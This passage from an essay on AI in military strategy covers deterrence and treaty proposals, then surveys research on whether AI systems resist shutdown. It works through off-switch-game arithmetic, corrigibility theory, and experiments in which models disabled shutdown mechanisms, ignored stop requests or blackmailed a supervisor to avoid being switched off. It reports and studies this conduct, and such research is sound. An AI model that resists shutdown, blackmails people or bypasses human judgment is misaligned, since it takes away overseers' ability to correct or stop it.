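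Even accurate information might not keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat works only if leaders already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. The paper also predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, because chips and training methods keep improving. If a dangerous system eventually needs only a small data centre, rivals will find it harder to locate and sabotage.

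*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats stable. This is a good argument for hotlines and agreed limits, but it doesn't show that the threats would stay stable in a crisis. Some RAND researchers prefer less threatening approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone down.

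MAIM is also poorly suited to stopping a military system already in use. Sabotage can ruin a training run that needs thousands of chips in one place, but a finished model can run in many places, including an army's own bunkers. Attacking the computers in those bunkers would look like an attempt to blind the army before an invasion. If a state let software judge which foreign projects to bomb, MAIM could lead to the kind of strike it would be meant to prevent.

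### A treaty to stop training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the AI model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the treaty would allow.

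To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards and locate those already in use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then possibly efforts to disrupt their projects.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need only

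10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

after five years, so a developer could train it without telling anyone. Limits on chips alone would therefore not work for long.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want some of the capabilities it would ban, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MIRI's proposed treaty addresses that suspicion with inspections and chip tracking, but it doesn't address the military demand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of extinction, so someone who thinks that risk is remote will probably reject the treaty.

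Enforcing a treaty could also bring back the risk of preventive war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) mentions Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres. Under a treaty, the attackers would at least be acting on a shared rule and, ideally, evidence from inspectors, but the state they bombed might still retaliate.

The agreement would make it easier to find the chips a runaway system was using, which could help with an emergency shutdown. But it mainly restricts training new models and deliberately leaves existing ones in use, so an army that already had a model capable of planning a strike could keep running it.

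## Would the systems resist being switched off?

An officer can revoke a command system's permissions within minutes if the system doesn't interfere. If it disabled the off switch or persuaded an administrator not to use it, revoking them could take much longer or fail. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The machines might allow this or resist it, depending largely on whether their goals favor obeying an order to stop.

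### Why a system might avoid shutdown

A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If that is its only goal, it has a reason to keep people away from its switch, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a system has to be running to achieve.

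The general argument for resistance does not apply to every design. A translation program that scores each sentence separately gains nothing from still running tomorrow. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that a system can also have several goals at once. Suppose finishing a mission is worth 10 points to a system and obeying a stop order is worth 15. Resisting would help with the mission, but the system does better by stopping. If obedience were worth only 5, it would do better by carrying on. We can't use the general argument to predict which will happen unless we know the system's goals and how much each one counts.

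Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that trained systems may be likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. In their model, training determines how an agent scores the situations it has met but not new ones, and every scoring rule that fits the training is equally likely. The agent might then face a new choice between shutting down and nine options that each let it keep returning to some state indefinitely. If it cares enough about the future, the chance that it will favour shutdown is at most about one in ten.

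Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these rules are equally likely. Models learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to cases they have never seen. A model that has learned to obey stop orders in one setting will therefore probably obey them in similar ones. But training can teach the wrong feature, as it did with the game character that ran to the end of the level instead of the coin.

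Thorstad's argument is about catastrophes that could end humanity, which would defeat many goals a system might have. The argument is less reassuring about a strike on one rival state, which could serve a goal such as protecting the system's own country.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would do better by leaving its off switch alone. The robot can carry out an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to produce whatever the human values. Switching off is worth 0, but the robot is unsure how valuable the action would be.

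Suppose the action is a strike, which the system values at +10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong. If the system is 60% confident that the strike is right, acting without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

A perfect human judge would allow every right strike and stop every wrong one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 8.5. Deferring to a perfect judge is still better, at 9.5, but a human who errs a fifth of the time would block some right strikes and allow some wrong ones. Deferring to that person is worth

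0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4,

so the system does better by bypassing the human.

| System's confidence | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a human who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With this human, the reason to defer disappears at about 89% confidence. A system that is 95% confident will defer only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. In general, the incentive to defer is

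Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the action's value, π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of that value, and E means the average over what the system thinks possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is perfectly rational, because the human's decision then works like free information. If the human presses the switch at random, the press carries no information and deferring never beats the best alternative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the dangerous combination as a robot that is too certain of what people want and knows that the human is irrational.

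A missile alarm could easily produce that combination. An officer with a few minutes to decide will make more mistakes than one with a week, while software with hundreds of sensors may report high confidence. In 1983, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm a high reliability rating, and Stanislav Petrov doubted it. A machine that relied on that rating and could bypass him would have treated his doubts as human error.

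Designers can make a system less certain of its goals, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the system can choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the only new information available. A system with other sources might do better by disabling the switch and gathering more information before deciding, and a military intelligence system would have many other sources.

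A system can also have reasons to defer other than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a system chooses between acting and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned. Developers could therefore reward a system for asking even when it is confident.

### The corrigibility problem

Nate Soares and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps these traits as it changes. They looked for a way to adjust a system's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before.

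Suppose a system expects 10 points if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. If a designer adds a bonus of 9 points for being switched off, the system still does better by disabling the switch. If the bonus is 11, it does better by pressing the switch itself. A bonus of exactly 10 makes it indifferent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say was the best result Soares's group could get. An indifferent system also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

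The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the difficulty is more general. He assumed, among other things, that an agent has consistent preferences and cares about tampering with the switch only for its effects. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the switch from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the switch stays unpressed. If it prefers what it expects after shutdown, it will try to get the switch pressed.

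Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a good hour to a bad hour but would have no preference between an hour and a day, so it would have no reason to fight for more time. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others reported in 2026 that they had trained agents roughly like this in small grid games. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. They learned to choose almost randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got.

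Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer longer games. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, about half of what it could have collected. An army might further object that a command system indifferent to how long it ran might also do little to avoid destruction by an enemy.

Thorstad also questions whether the theorem describes the situation that matters, in which someone asks the system to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a system might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then treat the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, which is that it works only if the system cares what people want and thinks they have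 a good reason for asking.

### Experiments on shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that some language models resist shutdown in simulations. In the later journal version, as Thorstad summarises it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

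An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. This fell to 2% when the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The results for the other ten models are some evidence against a general tendency to resist.

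In a test Anthropic ran the same year, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had written the emails to see whether this could happen, so the test shows that such blackmail is possible but not how common it is.

In February 2026 Palisade Research demonstrated resistance to shutdown on a physical robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested whether models judge a proposed replacement the same way when they are the ones being replaced. Most models without extra reasoning did not. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. A version of Claude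 Sonnet that also did well on a science test had the lowest rate of bias, 3.5%. The researchers conclude that greater capability doesn't make the bias inevitable.

A newer test used maths problems much like Palisade's. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* reports that the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI tested a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model disabled the shutdown mechanism in 39% of trials when given only a warning, and in 2.56% when clearly instructed to allow the shutdown. Fangcun AI judged this version safer than DeepSeek's earlier models in many respects, including obedience to such instructions.

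Another recent study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted stop requests into records of unfinished work on ordinary programming tasks and recorded how seven models responded. Its 63,000 tests used two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real developers' conversations. The models could check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% on the developers' conversations.

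In a smaller set of runs, the models had no way to check a request. The researchers also hid false stop requests, which the models should not obey, in files the models read during their tasks. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the higher rate.

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request it could check | Ignored or refused a genuine request it could not check | Stopped for a false request |
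|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the false ones. Qwen never stopped for a false request, but it ignored or refused nearly half of the genuine requests it could not check. Both errors would matter to an army. An enemy, for example, would want to switch off its air defences with a forged message. A signature check greatly reduced non-compliance for most models, but not for DeepSeek on this benchmark.

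These tests measured only how models responded after receiving a shutdown request. A model that persuaded its operator not to send one would have scored as fully compliant. None of the tasks involved weapons.

### A survival drive or a misread instruction?

Researchers disagree about what this behaviour means. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as its main task. The resistance stopped when the researchers clearly stated that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that it also stopped in three leading models when they were given information that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

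Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to finish tasks, so the two groups are closer than this may suggest. They differ more over whether clear instructions are enough. According to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall notes that resistance disappeared in one experiment but partly persisted in a much larger one, and he considers the reason an open question.

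Biyani and colleagues provide evidence for both explanations. In 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious, which looks like confusion about who was giving orders. In another 22%, it put the task first. In the developers' conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubts about the sender can't explain those. But the test instructions listed postponing and refusing as available actions, and in most of the non-compliant responses in these conversations, the model chose one of them. In nearly a fifth, the model agreed to stop but chose the wrong action. The 1.4% rate may therefore overstate deliberate resistance.

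I would expect the distinction to matter more for the remedy than for the danger. -->
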